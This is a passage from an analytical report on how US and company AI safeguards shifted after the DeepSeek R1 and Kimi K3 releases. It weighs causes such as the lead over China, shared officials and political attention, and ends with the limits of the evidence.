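"The Trump administration" is also too broad to explain much by itself, because the same government later changed direction. In June 2026 Trump signed the order on voluntary government tests of new models, which Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described as a shift from his hands-off approach. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, attributed the wider return to testing to the danger of cyberattacks with models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and added that the approaching midterm elections may have played a part. Neither explanation involves a larger American lead. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that CAISI's tests grew out of a process that Biden's government had set up, so some of the old protection survived the change of president.

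Restraint between the US and China also recovered a little under Trump. Lintz had suggested in January 2025 that Trump might be better placed than others to make a treaty with China, as Richard Nixon had been to open relations with it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun. The dialogue is far from a treaty, but Trump's presidency clearly did not push every safeguard in the same direction.

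K3 allows a rough comparison, because Trump was president before and after its release. If a strong Chinese model were enough to make his government cut back on testing, that should have happened in the summer of 2026. Instead, CAISI tested K3, and the White House reached its accord with American developers in September. But the break-in at Hugging Face may have hidden K3's effect by giving officials a strong reason to want more safeguards at the same time.

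### Four kinds of link between safeguards

Safeguards can depend on one another in several ways, and a belief about the US lead is only one of them.

Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a clear example of a shared premise. One of its promises to hold back highly capable models depends on the company's lead, so bad news about the lead would weaken both that promise and any national plan to slow down. The evidence for this link is strong because Anthropic wrote the condition into the policy. There is no evidence that R1 triggered the condition, since the policy came out 13 months later.

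The same few people can also make decisions about several layers. Sacks used R1 to defend the end of Biden's rules, and Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* lists him among three officials who were to lead the AI Action Plan. In 2026, after he had given up his official title, he secured the 30-day limit on government reviews and kept them voluntary, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The evidence that Sacks was involved in all these decisions is good, but his exact influence is harder to judge because the account of the 2026 order relies on one unnamed source and Trump himself had disliked the earlier draft.

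This link can produce changes that look like a response to a shock. Sacks had opposed heavy regulation for years, so R1 gave him a new example but did not change his mind. Howard Lutnick had formal authority over two layers because the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau that writes the chip rules. He could therefore change both to suit his preferences, even in a year without a Chinese breakthrough.

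OpenAI's clause on rivals shows how one company's safeguards can depend on another's conduct. The clause can apply even if the rival is neither Chinese nor close to overtaking OpenAI. Its wording is strong evidence of a link between companies' safeguards, but OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, so its practical effect is unknown.

Politicians also have limited time and attention. In November 2026, after the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress increasingly favoured limiting chip exports to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense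 Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

These proposals predate the scandal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had put the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill by 15 July. That was the day before K3 came out and months before Huang resigned. There is fairly good evidence that public attention helped the bills along, but only weak evidence that it drew attention away from other safeguards. Lintz thought the media had neglected extreme AI risks for a year before R1, so DeepSeek could at most have continued that neglect.

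### How one shock can push safeguards in opposite directions

News that a rival is closer makes it less attractive to slow yourself down and more attractive to slow the rival down. Suppose an official wants the United States to stay at least six months ahead. The official is considering a testing rule that would delay American models by three months and a chip rule that would add four months to the lead.

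| Estimated lead | Time available for safety | Time available with the chip rule | Is a three-month testing delay affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 22 months | Yes, with or without the chip rule |
| 7 months | 1 month | 5 months | Only with the chip rule |

When the estimate falls from 24 months to seven, the official turns against the testing rule but supports the chip rule more strongly, because it now makes the time available for safety five times as long. Before, it lengthened that time by less than a quarter. These numbers are invented, but Amodei's case for combining a slower pace with strict chip controls follows the same logic.

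People with different aims can also use the same event in opposite ways. The day after K3's release, Sacks warned that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with its responses to AI, including a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggested that Sacks was replying to that proposal.

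Within a week, though, a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, K3 was a reason to enforce the chip rules more strictly. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described how K3 also started an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. So people used one release to argue both for fewer rules on American developers and for more restrictions on Chinese ones.

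This makes a total collapse less likely than if every safeguard weakened at once. But a stronger safeguard can make up for a weaker one only if both protect against the same danger. Tighter chip controls may delay the next Chinese model, but they don't stop someone who has already downloaded R1 from misusing it.

### Limits of the evidence

R1 was a single event, and the new presidency began on the day of its release. The choice of layers also makes the shock look broader than it was. These six are on the list because people argued about them after R1, so it omits safeguards that the debate hardly touched, including important ones such as controls on the reagents for biological weapons. A fair test would have required listing the safeguards before January 2025 and then counting how many changed.

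What people believed is much easier to observe than how much protection they had. Everyone could see that the US institute had dropped "safety" from its name, but outsiders knew far less about whether its tests had improved or worsened. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, a commentary on Trump's 2026 order, reports that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff and that the results of the new tests would be classified. The government's main cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200. These figures are better evidence about protection than the name change, but they don't measure how many dangerous models the testers would catch.

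The same problem affects export controls. In January 2025 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to take full effect. If he was right, people were debating whether R1 had defeated the controls before the controls had had much effect.

Two shocks, R1 and K3, are too few to calculate how strongly the layers' failures are correlated. If each layer moved by a different amount in the second shock than in the first, the correlation between any two layers would be exactly +1 or −1, even if the layers were unrelated. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 29 comparable and independent shocks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

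### Evidence that could separate the causes

Better records could still show which causes mattered most, even without more shocks.

- **Dated drafts.** If OpenAI had already drafted its clause on rivals before 20 January 2025, R1 did not cause it. The same goes for any early plan to rename the American or British institute. If the first drafts date from February, R1 remains a possible cause, but so do Trump's first weeks in office.
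- **Other countries.** R1 reached the whole world in the same week, but only the United States had a new president. If R1 weakened government testing, safety institutes in countries such as Japan and Canada should have lost staff or powers too. If American politics was responsible, the losses should be greatest in the United States and in countries that feared its retaliation. The comparison would not be perfect, because most of these countries depend on American AI companies.
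- **Differences between companies.** A developer that lost many users to DeepSeek's app should have hurried its releases more than one that sold mainly to large businesses. If all of them sped up equally, a cause they shared, such as competition among American developers, is more likely.
- **Direct measures of protection.** Researchers could compare the number of days that testers had with each model before and after R1, and how many serious faults they found. For chip controls, the equivalent is the computing power that Chinese developers could actually use each month.

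Companies and governments hold most of this information. The public figures on testing time come largely from press reports about a few OpenAI models. That is too little evidence to separate DeepSeek's effect from the pressure American companies were already putting on each other.
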